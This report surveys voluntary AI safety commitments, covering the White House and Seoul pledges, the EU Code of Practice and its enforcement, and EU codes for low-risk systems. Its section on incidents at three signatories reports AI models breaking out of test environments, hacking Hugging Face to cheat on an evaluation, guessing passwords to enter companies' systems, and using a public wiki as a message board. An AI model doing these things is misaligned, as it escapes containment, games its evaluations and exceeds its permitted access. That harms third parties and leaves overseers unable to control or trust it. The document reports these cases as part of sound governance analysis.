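A lack of public disclosure is stronger evidence of a broken promise for some commitments than for others. Wang and colleagues accept that a company has good reason not to disclose how it guards its model weights, since the details could help a thief. Some companies that scored zero on that commitment may therefore have good security. A reward for reporting flaws, however, works only if outsiders know about it, so a company that advertises none probably has none. Eight companies scored zero on the commitment to reward such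 reports. Six showed no evidence of testing their models by attacking them (red-teaming), although this was the first thing they had promised.

The researchers also refused some of the credit that companies claimed. Salesforce, for example, cited its reward program as a way of finding AI flaws but did not state that the program covered its AI systems. Some of the promises were too vague to test properly. The companies committed to "protecting children", and Meta got a point for working with child-protection organisations even though the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Two researchers independently scored every company and disagreed on 117 of the 480 decisions, which they settled with their colleagues. One indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is not meaningful, but the gap between OpenAI and Apple is too large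 to come from differences in judgement.

#### What the scores cannot show

The study cannot show whether signing changed what companies did, because Wang and colleagues had no scores for the companies from before they signed, or for any company that never signed. Part of their search went back to the start of 2023, so a company could earn a point there for something it had done months before signing. Members of 33/50 likewise met part of their pledges with cuts they had made before the program existed.

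The scores suggest self-selection. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed in September, but this is nearly the same finding, because the July group was the six forum members plus Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, below the September group's average of 45%, so signing early does not seem to have raised scores by itself. Wang and colleagues think the July signers' businesses already fitted the commitments better. Companies with large safety teams would have done much of this work anyway, and the forum may also have helped its members by publishing advice on how to meet such commitments.

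### Who published a safety framework after Seoul

The Seoul signatories promised a specific document by a specific date, which made their promise much easier to check. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks the results in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

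Three of the 12 frameworks cannot count as an effect of the Seoul summit, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before they signed (METR, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2024). The other nine companies published theirs after the Seoul text had given them a reason to, most of them before or around the French summit in February 2025. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update to a scientific review that governments commissioned, found that the number of companies with frameworks had more than doubled during 2025, so no more than five can have had one when that year began. xAI was late, releasing its final version in August, six months after the French summit.

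The commitments probably caused some of the nine companies to publish frameworks. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two large Chinese developers that had not signed, had not published frameworks, although two companies are a weak comparison group. The threat of American federal regulation is unlikely to explain the timing, since most of the frameworks appeared in the year the new administration dropped its predecessor's order. European law may have had more influence, because the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

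#### Missing thresholds and missing stops

A company's published framework may omit some of what the company promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists which elements appear in each of 12 frameworks. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine describe when the company would halt a release, and eight describe when it would halt development. Only six contain all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. By this count, only six of the 20 signatories had published the core of what the Seoul text required.

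The count shows only whether an element is present. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines how much each framework commits a company to do. The team, mostly from SaferAI, a group that assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% for exemplary treatment, and "we may consider" scored lower than "we will".

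The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted the best of the 12 companies' provisions on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. Eight of the companies also appear in Wang and colleagues' study, and the two rankings are similar.

| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) |
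|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The other four frameworks scored 24% (G42), 16% (xAI), 11% (Magic) and 10% (Naver). Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third, but this is still a reason to be careful with that score.

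The criteria go well beyond the Seoul text, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company kept 18% of its promise. On some points, though, a low score does suggest a shortfall. The Seoul text requires that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". None of the 12 companies scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds rely on unmeasurable words such as "severe". Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without clearly explaining why, although the Seoul signatories had promised to give public reasons for any change.

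xAI shows how a company can adjust a promise to fit its product. Its draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability, and the final framework, released a month later, had no such thresholds. xAI had also committed to share the results of its safety tests, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

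### The case for early promises

Governments and companies defended the commitments mainly as a first step. *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the UK government's press release for the Seoul commitments, quotes Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, as saying that the commitments laid a foundation for domestic regulation. In the same release, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but said regulation would have to accompany them, and Ben Garfinkel, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, predicted that they would speed up shared standards and help the public judge companies.

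Garfinkel's prediction has held up fairly well. The frameworks have enough in common for METR to compare them element by element, and the companies have published enough for SaferAI to score them against each other. The companies also started early, with the first signing in July 2023, about two and a half years before an American law required any of them to have a safety framework.

Flexibility is the other main argument. Anna Makanju of OpenAI praised the Seoul text for letting companies refine their approach as the science developed. A threshold that a legislature fixed in 2023 might well have been wrong by 2025. Bengio and colleagues agree that the voluntary form makes frameworks easier to adapt, but also call it a limitation. A company may remove a threshold because the science has changed or because its own model has crossed it, and outsiders often cannot tell which.

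The best evidence that these promises can affect conduct is that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported stronger safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Safety frameworks are meant to work this way, with test results triggering protections the company planned in advance. But all three companies had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so this is better evidence for frameworks than for asking reluctant companies to sign a pledge. The evidence also comes from the companies' own reports.

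### From promise to law

California turned the central Seoul promise into a legal duty. Its Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties on large developers from January 2027, so there is no record of compliance yet. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also asks signatories for a framework.

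The California law addresses two weaknesses of the Seoul commitments. It applies to large developers whether or not they signed, and it penalizes violations. But each company still writes the framework it must follow. A promise to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise to pause training at a precise threshold, which makes it harder to enforce. The most negligent members of Safe Harbor were similarly hard to prosecute because they had published no privacy policy to break.

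There is already one sign that companies respond to this incentive. In December 2025, a month before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues kept scoring the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. Anthropic may simply have limited the new document to what the law required, but it promised less in the document it wrote for the regulator than in the voluntary policy.

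It is much harder to tell whether the law has changed how companies test or secure their models. Companies now publish more, but they choose most of what outsiders see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that most outside assessments rest on public information and public products. Developers that give assessors confidential access usually do so under separate contracts whose terms are rarely public, and they can influence what the assessors examine and publish. The paper proposes independent audits with access to a company's records, staff and internal systems. This form of third-party certification would be more demanding than ISO 14001, because the auditors would judge the company's safety practices as well as check its claims about them.

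### Revised promises and a federal inquiry in 2026

Companies have continued to rewrite their commitments. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from September 2023 to May 2025 and five more from February 2026 onwards, starting with version 3.0. The 34% score that Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic is for version 2.2, not the current policy. These revisions show how hard it is to hold a company to a text that it can replace several times a year, though their number does not show whether the promises became stronger or weaker.

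*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares several ways of governing AI, rates the leading developers' voluntary commitments as "failing" on four of six dimensions and "strained" on the other two. Its main objection is that the companies define what safety means, judge whether they have achieved it and interpret the results. It also argues that when one company lowers its standards, competition gives the others a reason to follow. Some companies' frameworks make this easier. Stelling and colleagues found that several measure the company's own risk relative to that of its competitors. The ratings assess whether such commitments can be a legitimate form of authority, so they add little evidence on how companies behaved.

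The FTC has meanwhile begun to investigate companies under laws that already apply to them. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the agency confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law, in an inquiry it began that summer. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

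The agency made no public allegation when it confirmed the subpoenas, and nothing indicates that the White House or Seoul commitments are its main concern. But it can treat a broken public promise as deception, as it did with Safe Harbor members, so a voluntary safety policy may carry more legal weight than the companies expected when they wrote it. That could lead companies to keep their promises or to make fewer of them.

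Anthropic and OpenAI also scored highest in both the Wang et al. and Stelling et al. studies. Both companies have many users and publish a lot about their models, which makes their failures easier to see, so this does not mean that well-documented companies behave worse. But a high score for published commitments did not prevent an investigation into a company's safety incidents.

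## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union wrote duties for providers of general-purpose AI models into the AI Act, and independent experts then drafted a voluntary code on how to meet them. The White House and Seoul promises, by contrast, came before any law required them.

Article 53 of the Act binds every provider that places such a model on the EU market, even one based elsewhere. The provider must document the model, inform the authorities and the companies that build on it, have a policy for obeying EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning the most advanced ones, which could cause harm on a large scale. As passed, the Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must also test for and reduce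 these risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the models secure.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, although the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. The Code of Practice came out on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that providers who sign the Code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. A provider that refuses to sign must still meet the duties, so the Code extends nothing to unregulated firms, apart from one optional clause. It can still show how firms treat a voluntary text backed by binding law.

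### What the three chapters ask for

The transparency chapter includes a form where providers can record the information that Article 53 requires. Kennedys, a law firm, notes that signatories must also respond within 14 days to requests from companies that build on their model. A start-up building a legal assistant, for example, could ask what the model does badly.

Under the copyright chapter, signatories adopt a copyright policy, exclude piracy sites when collecting web data and try to prevent the model from producing infringing output. According to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*, the drafters removed a measure requiring developers to verify the source of copyrighted data they get from third parties. Lawyers at William Fry argue that unlawful content could therefore enter training data undetected, although rights holders can still take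 action against a signatory.

The safety and security chapter, the longest, covers only models with systemic risk. Its signatories write a safety framework, as the Seoul companies promised to do, but must also report to a regulator on how they applied it to each model. EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* mentions interviews, surveys and community consultation as ways to find out how a model affects people.

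Part of the chapter concerns companies' internal organisation. Commitment 8 divides responsibility for risk into four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the management works. The provider must give the people in these roles enough money, staff, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study with a checklist for companies, came out 15 months after the Code because the division of roles still needed clarifying. Clear breaches are hard to identify when a text is this open to interpretation, which was also a problem with the Seoul frameworks.

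### What a signature is worth

The main benefit of signing is a simpler relationship with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. In its answers to common questions, the Commission promises to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code. It also said that, at first, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that observers expected signatories to face smaller fines as well as less scrutiny.

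A company that does not sign the Code must show by other means that it complies with the Act and report its measures to the AI Office. The Commission expects the company to explain how those measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. The company may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models than signatories do. Members of the 33/50 program seem to have received lighter scrutiny unofficially, whereas the Commission announced in advance that signatories would receive it.

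Because of the comparison with the Code, a company that refuses to sign can still end up judging its own practices against the text. If it then adopts some of the measures, their adoption is the same kind of spillover that complicated studies of the environmental programs.

### The one part that could reach exempt models

A provider that neither has nor plans a model with systemic risk falls outside Article 55, but it may still sign the safety chapter. It would then name the models it will apply the measures to. This is the only opt-in element in the Code.

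No provider seems to have announced using the clause. The Commission's list names companies but not models, so a company could have used it without outsiders knowing. Some signatories, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, are unlikely to have a model with systemic risk, and a general signature does not show that they apply the safety chapter to anything.

The lack of volunteers is not surprising. Signing makes it easier to prove compliance with Article 55, which a company not bound by that article doesn't need to do. Such a company would take on the most expensive chapter of the Code and gain a better reputation at most. The small American companies that could choose whether to buy an auditor's opinion on their internal controls faced a similar decision, and fewer than 6% of them bought one.

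### A list that grew and then shrank

Uptake was quick at first. Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies had signed the code on the day the Commission published its first list of signatories. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, a newsletter from early 2026, counted 29. The list then lost eight names and gained one before enforcement began.

| Date | Companies on the list |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | 26 |
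| Early 2026 | 29 (28, plus xAI for the safety chapter) |
| 1 August 2026 | 22 (21, plus xAI for the safety chapter) |
| September 2026 | 22 (unchanged) |

The eight that left were Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. The newcomer was AI Studio Delta. A ninth company, Re-AuditIA, appears in the copy of the first list in ciplawyer.cn (2025). It had already left by early 2026, unless it had changed its name.

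The Commission has not said why the names disappeared. Signatories can withdraw at any time, so the companies may have left by choice, or the Commission may have tidied its list. None of the eight is a well-known model developer. The Code was also open to "potential future" providers, so some of them may never have had a model that the Act covers. If so, signing required nothing of them, and their departure did not change how anyone builds AI. Alternatively, they may have had small models in scope and decided, as enforcement approached, that the Code was too much work. No public evidence shows which explanation is right.

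The departure of eight signatories hardly affected coverage. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed at the start and were still on the list in September 2026. The other companies missing from the list matter more than those eight.

The share of providers that have signed the code is harder to estimate because nobody has published how many providers Article 53 binds. In August 2026 the Commission sent questions to more than 30 of them, mainly companies with which it was not yet in informal contact. The 22 signatories would be at most about 40% of all providers if none of those companies had signed, but the share could be higher if many had.

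Nine of the 20 companies that joined the Seoul commitments are also on the EU list, counting xAI. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Code has a regulator behind it, so the lower number could mean that companies are more careful about promises that someone may check. But some Seoul signatories, such as Samsung and Naver, may have had less reason to sign a European document, and others may have had no model on the EU market.

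#### Meta and the Chinese developers

Meta is the only large American model developer that publicly refused to sign the Code. In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the AI Act. Meta's refusal did not release it from Articles 53 and 55 of the Act.

Kaplan's second objection, that the Code goes beyond the Act, is partly right. The Code is more detailed than the Act, and it has to be, because merely repeating the law would give nobody any certainty. No court has decided whether a particular measure goes beyond what Article 55 requires. His first objection, that the Code creates legal uncertainty, is weaker, because a company that doesn't sign must work out for itself what counts as compliance. Digital Watch's lawyers saw more legal uncertainty for companies outside the Code than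 for those inside it.

xAI took a middle position by signing only the safety chapter. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. This was an unusual choice, since the safety chapter is the most demanding of the three. It suggests that xAI's objections concerned training data and not the testing of models.

No Chinese provider is on the list, although at least one Chinese company, Zhipu, had joined the Seoul commitments on AI safety. The Act applies equally to Chinese and American companies that place models on the EU market, and the Commission has the same powers over both. But fines and orders are harder to enforce against a company with no European offices, and a developer cannot easily withdraw model weights it has released for download.

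### What signatories have done since

The Code gives outsiders little to inspect. Signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, and must publish summaries only where doing so helps assess or reduce a systemic risk. Mistral's failure to publish a framework, for example, broke its Seoul promise but does not show that it breached the Code.

Stelling and colleagues scored the published frameworks of 12 companies, which allows a rough comparison between signatories and Meta. Seven of the 12, including xAI, have signed the EU Code, and their average score is 21%, the same as Meta's. The other four non-signatories (G42, Nvidia, Magic and Naver) average 15%. Most of these frameworks predate the Code, so the scores reflect what kind of company signed rather than the effect of signing. Still, they don't support the idea that Meta, the largest company to refuse, was less careful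 than the companies that signed.

*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026, at least two days before enforcement began, OpenAI published an account of how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code. A company's own account is weak evidence of its conduct. The events of that summer are better evidence because they tested specific commitments.

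#### Incidents at three signatories

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Google model entered three companies' systems after finding information online and guessing passwords. In the best-known case, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) says the models did this to cheat on their evaluation.

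All three companies have signed the code. Under its safety chapter, they have committed to reassess risks after a serious incident, report the incident, and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI never submitted the report the Act required.

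OpenAI did file a report on another incident, in which its agents used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission would not say when the report arrived. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before the company publicly confirmed it on 5 September. The timing matters because Article 55 requires reports without undue delay.

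The missing RubyGems report is the clearest known failure by a signatory, and it concerns a duty that would have applied without the Code. It shows that a signature, a legal duty and the prospect of a fine were not enough to make a leading company report every serious incident. It does not show that signatories behave worse than Meta, because companies that test and publish more have more known incidents.

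#### Thin summaries of training data

Article 53 requires every provider to publish a summary of its training data, using a template from the Commission. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* found that many developers had given only cursory information or none. The reporting does not distinguish signatories of the Code from other developers, so it cannot show whether the Code helped. It suggests that many companies largely treated this binding rule as voluntary in the year before enforcement.

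Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that knowing what a dataset contains does not reveal the practices, standards and reasons behind it. An author reading even a complete summary might learn that a company trained on a large collection of books, but not why it kept some and removed others.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or have others test it, and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, far more than the $1 million per violation under California's law.

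Before ordering a measure, the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments. The Commission can then make those commitments binding, which no government could do with the White House or Seoul promises.

#### The first requests

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, titled "Simple request for information". *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers before the AI Office, reports that they were not easy to answer. Mätzler describes the supervision up to then as very cooperative. The requests showed that the AI Office now expected providers to have their documentation ready, and either to have signed the Code or to be meeting its three chapters in another way.

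The questions had two strands. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, including companies that had not published the training summary or had ignored informal questions. Some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety:

- how they protect a model against theft, whether by people or by another AI
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations
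- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the recipients of the requests. She told Euractiv that some providers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. This fits the Commission's promise of lighter treatment for signatories, who meet the AI Office regularly in a taskforce. But she attributed the exemptions to dialogue rather than to signing the code, so they do not prove that signing itself led to lighter treatment.

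#### From questions to threats

The incidents soon brought signatories under closer scrutiny. On 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

In October Virkkunen said that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests covering security, external evaluation and model monitoring. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Euronews reported that the requests concerned the Hugging Face hack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office sent them after deciding that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. Signing the Code evidently did not protect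 either company from formal questions once something went wrong.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked both companies for additional information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

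By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no fine and no order against any provider of a general-purpose model. Four months is a short time to build a case, so it may still act. Companies know the Commission's powers but cannot yet tell how it will use them. The EPA's threat in the High Production Volume Challenge also worked best before companies saw how slowly the agency acted.

#### Limits on what the AI Office can do

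The AI Office is small for the task. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the combined staff of its units for AI regulation and for the risks of the most advanced models at 71, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. Stan counts 36 people in the evaluation unit. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the AI Office, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes new channels for complaints and for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers may be especially useful because much of what the safety chapter requires happens inside companies.

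How the law applies before a model's release is also in dispute. The Commission maintains that providers must manage systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, points out that the Act is product legislation, centered on placing products on the market. That makes it unclear how the AI Office can use its powers over a model that has hacked someone during a test before reaching the market.

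The Code may help with this problem. Harshvardhan Pandit, of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators examine whether OpenAI and Anthropic have kept the commitments they signed. Their promises on incidents are more specific than the Act, and a company would find it awkward to argue that the law does not cover conduct it has promised to manage. If this approach works, the Code will give the Commission more leverage over signatories than over Meta. But a signatory can leave at any time, so the leverage lasts only while leaving would be worse for the company than staying.

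### Too heavy, too weak or too close to industry

Defenders of the Code say it provides legal certainty. The Act states its duties in general terms, and companies that want to comply need to know what a regulator will accept. All the large developers that signed at the start have stayed, even after enforcement began, which suggests that they found the Code less burdensome than proving compliance alone. They may still dislike it, because companies that stay out can expect more questions from the regulator.

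In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google said it joined in the hope that the Code would help Europeans get advanced AI tools. It acknowledged that the final version was better than the first, but still feared that the Act and the Code would slow AI development and deployment in Europe. According to Bertuzzi, the US administration went further and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The accusation has some merit, because a voluntary code that spares its signatories some scrutiny puts pressure on other companies to sign. Suppliers faced similar pressure when car makers demanded ISO 14001 from them. But the binding obligations come from the Act, which would have applied to these companies without the Code.

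Critics on the other side doubt that anyone can check what companies report. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that companies partly define compliance by their own criteria. A developer decides what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and it does not have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without telling companies how to decide. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

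The RubyGems case supports this criticism. If the Commission depends on companies to report their own incidents, it may learn about an unreported one only when outside researchers find it. Researchers made the RubyGems event public in September, four months after it happened.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) warn in *Regulating AI Agents* that the wide discretion the Act leaves to providers, and companies' involvement in writing standards, could weaken the limits on AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. But they also find the Code stricter than the Act on one important point, because it requires extensive measures against deliberate misuse of agents, to which the Act pays little attention. Any capture of the drafting by companies was therefore only partial. The deleted check on third-party data is the most concrete sign of a concession, though it does not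 show who asked for the deletion.

Of these objections, the doubts about verification have the most evidence behind them. They rest on an unreported incident and missing summaries of training data, whereas the complaint that the Code is too burdensome rests mostly on companies' predictions.

### The code on labelling AI-generated content

A second EU code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, attracted far more companies. From 2 August 2026 the Act requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content and requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to label them. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. Independent experts wrote the voluntary code on how to meet these duties. The European Commission reported that about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, roughly half of them small or recent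 companies.

That is more than eight times the 22 on the other list, but the two numbers are not comparable measures of uptake. The general-purpose AI code is relevant only to companies that make such models, while the transparency code could be relevant to any business that publishes AI-generated images or text. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Lufthansa, Bulgari and the energy company Iberdrola among those that signed as users of AI. The total of 190 is very small compared with the number of businesses in Europe that use such tools.

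The labelling code is also easier to comply with. A company can mark an image with existing software, whereas the safety chapter requires it to test for chemical weapons risks and reorganise its management. Marking AI-generated content was also the White House commitment that companies kept best, at least by Wang and colleagues' generous scoring.

Meta signed the labelling code, so its refusal to sign the general-purpose Code was an objection to that text rather than to European codes in general. The labelling code's commitments were modest, while those in the general-purpose Code were larger. A legal duty was about to apply in the first case and also applied in the second, so the threat of a binding rule cannot explain why Meta signed only one.

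The labelling code also has a small opt-in element. The duty to mark content falls on providers of AI systems, but providers of the underlying models and makers of marking and detection software may sign the same section. They have a commercial reason to join, because their customers need marks that meet the legal standard. A model developer that builds marking into its model saves each customer the work. These companies resemble the American firms that adopted European privacy principles to keep customers bound by European law.

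## EU codes of conduct for low-risk AI systems

Most AI systems on the European market are covered by neither the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems nor its duties for general-purpose models. For these systems, the Act relies on the voluntary codes of conduct in Article 95, but as of early December 2026 nobody seems to have published one. The closest substitutes are the AI Pact, a set of pledges that the European Commission collects from companies, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but neither deals specifically with low-risk systems.

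### The four paragraphs of Article 95

Paragraph 1 requires the AI Office and the member states to "encourage and facilitate" the voluntary codes, which should take account of good industry practice and what is technically possible.

Paragraph 2 covers other goals and applies to all AI systems, and to the companies that use them as well as those that build them. It lists following the EU's ethical guidelines, limiting energy use, teaching staff about AI, building diverse development teams and protecting vulnerable people. Codes on these matters need clear objectives and indicators that measure progress, which paragraph 1 does not require.

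Paragraph 3 lets almost anyone involved write a code, including a single provider or a trade association, with or without help from campaigners and academics. Le Goff (2025), in *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI*, expected European standards bodies to draft the codes on energy use, but the article does not give them that job. Le Goff's main objection, that a provider can decline to join, still stands. Paragraph 4 asks the authorities to consider the needs of small companies.

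The article sets no deadline for producing a code, offers no reward for joining one and does not require anyone to check whether members follow it. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, noted that the first draft of the Act also gave no guidance on whether or how anyone would assess adherence. The final text mentions "governance mechanisms" but leaves them to whoever writes the code.

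### What a small firm would have to do

A company with ten employees that sells shift-planning software to restaurants, for example, first has to work out whether its product is high-risk. That depends on the product's intended purpose. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers worker management, including systems that allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits. Software that ranks waiters by punctuality and gives the most punctual the Saturday shifts is therefore high-risk, while software that only matches each person's stated availability and contract hours to the opening times probably is not.

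A tool that helps people write emails is a clearer example of a low-risk system, unless its maker sells it for a purpose listed as high-risk, such as marking exams. A low-risk system can still have legal duties, since a tool that generates text may have to mark its output as artificial.

Suppose the company sells the simple planner and decides to follow all seven high-risk requirements anyway.

| Article | Requirement | What it would mean for the planner |
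|---|---|---|
| 9 | Find foreseeable risks, reduce them and keep doing so | List the ways a rota could harm someone, such as a late closing shift before an early start |
| 10 | Use suitable data and check it for bias | See whether the old rotas it learned from gave some groups fewer hours |
| 11 | Keep technical documentation | Describe the design and tests, and update the file with each release |
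| 12 | Record events automatically | Log each rota and the information behind it |
| 13 | Tell customers how to use the system and where it fails | Warn managers that it copes badly with sudden illness |
| 14 | Let people oversee the system | Allow a manager to change any shift before staff see it |
| 15 | Make it accurate, robust and secure | Test it with missing data and protect staff records |

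Any usable shift-planning tool already lets a manager move a shift, so a code that counted this as human oversight would have no additional effect. Documentation is more of a burden, because a firm of ten people has to find someone to keep it up to date.

The check for bias also used to raise a legal problem. To learn whether the planner gives fewer hours to one ethnic group, the company needs to know who belongs to that group, and data protection law tightly restricts the use of such information. The AI Act originally made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act dated 8 July 2026, extends the exception to other providers where the check is strictly necessary and no other data would do. It creates no duty to run the check, but a provider that volunteers to follow Article 10 can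 now do so more fully.

The company would get little in return. It might win some trust, and it would be better prepared if it later added the ranking feature, but restaurants have no particular reason to ask for compliance. A restaurant that used the ranking version would need proper documentation from the supplier because it would have legal duties, such as following the instructions, assigning someone to oversee the system and informing staff, while a restaurant that uses the simple version has none of these duties. American firms joined the European privacy schemes because they had customers with legal duties, and that pressure is missing here. Small American companies that can choose whether to buy an auditor's opinion are in a similar position, and few buy one.

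A code under paragraph 1 would also omit the procedures for checking compliance, because they lie outside the seven requirements. The European Commission explains that providers of high-risk systems must run a quality management system, put the product through a conformity assessment before selling it, register it in a public database and report serious incidents. A firm that followed the code voluntarily could skip all of these duties, and its customers would then have only its own assurance that it had met the seven requirements.

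### Who decides what is high-risk

Providers partly decide for themselves which of the two classes a system falls into. Under Article 6(3), a system in a listed area is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a decision that a person will make. A tool that puts job applicants' CVs into a standard format could qualify, but one that scores the applicants could not, because the exception never applies to systems that profile people. The planner that ranks waiters would stay high-risk for the same reason.

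Under Article 6(4), a provider that considers its system not to be high-risk must write down its assessment before it sells the system, and national authorities can ask to see it. The provider must also enter the system in the EU database. The 2026 amendment kept these duties but shortened the entry, which no longer has to summarise the provider's reasons. Outsiders will be able to see which condition a company relies on to declare its product not high-risk, but not its reasoning.

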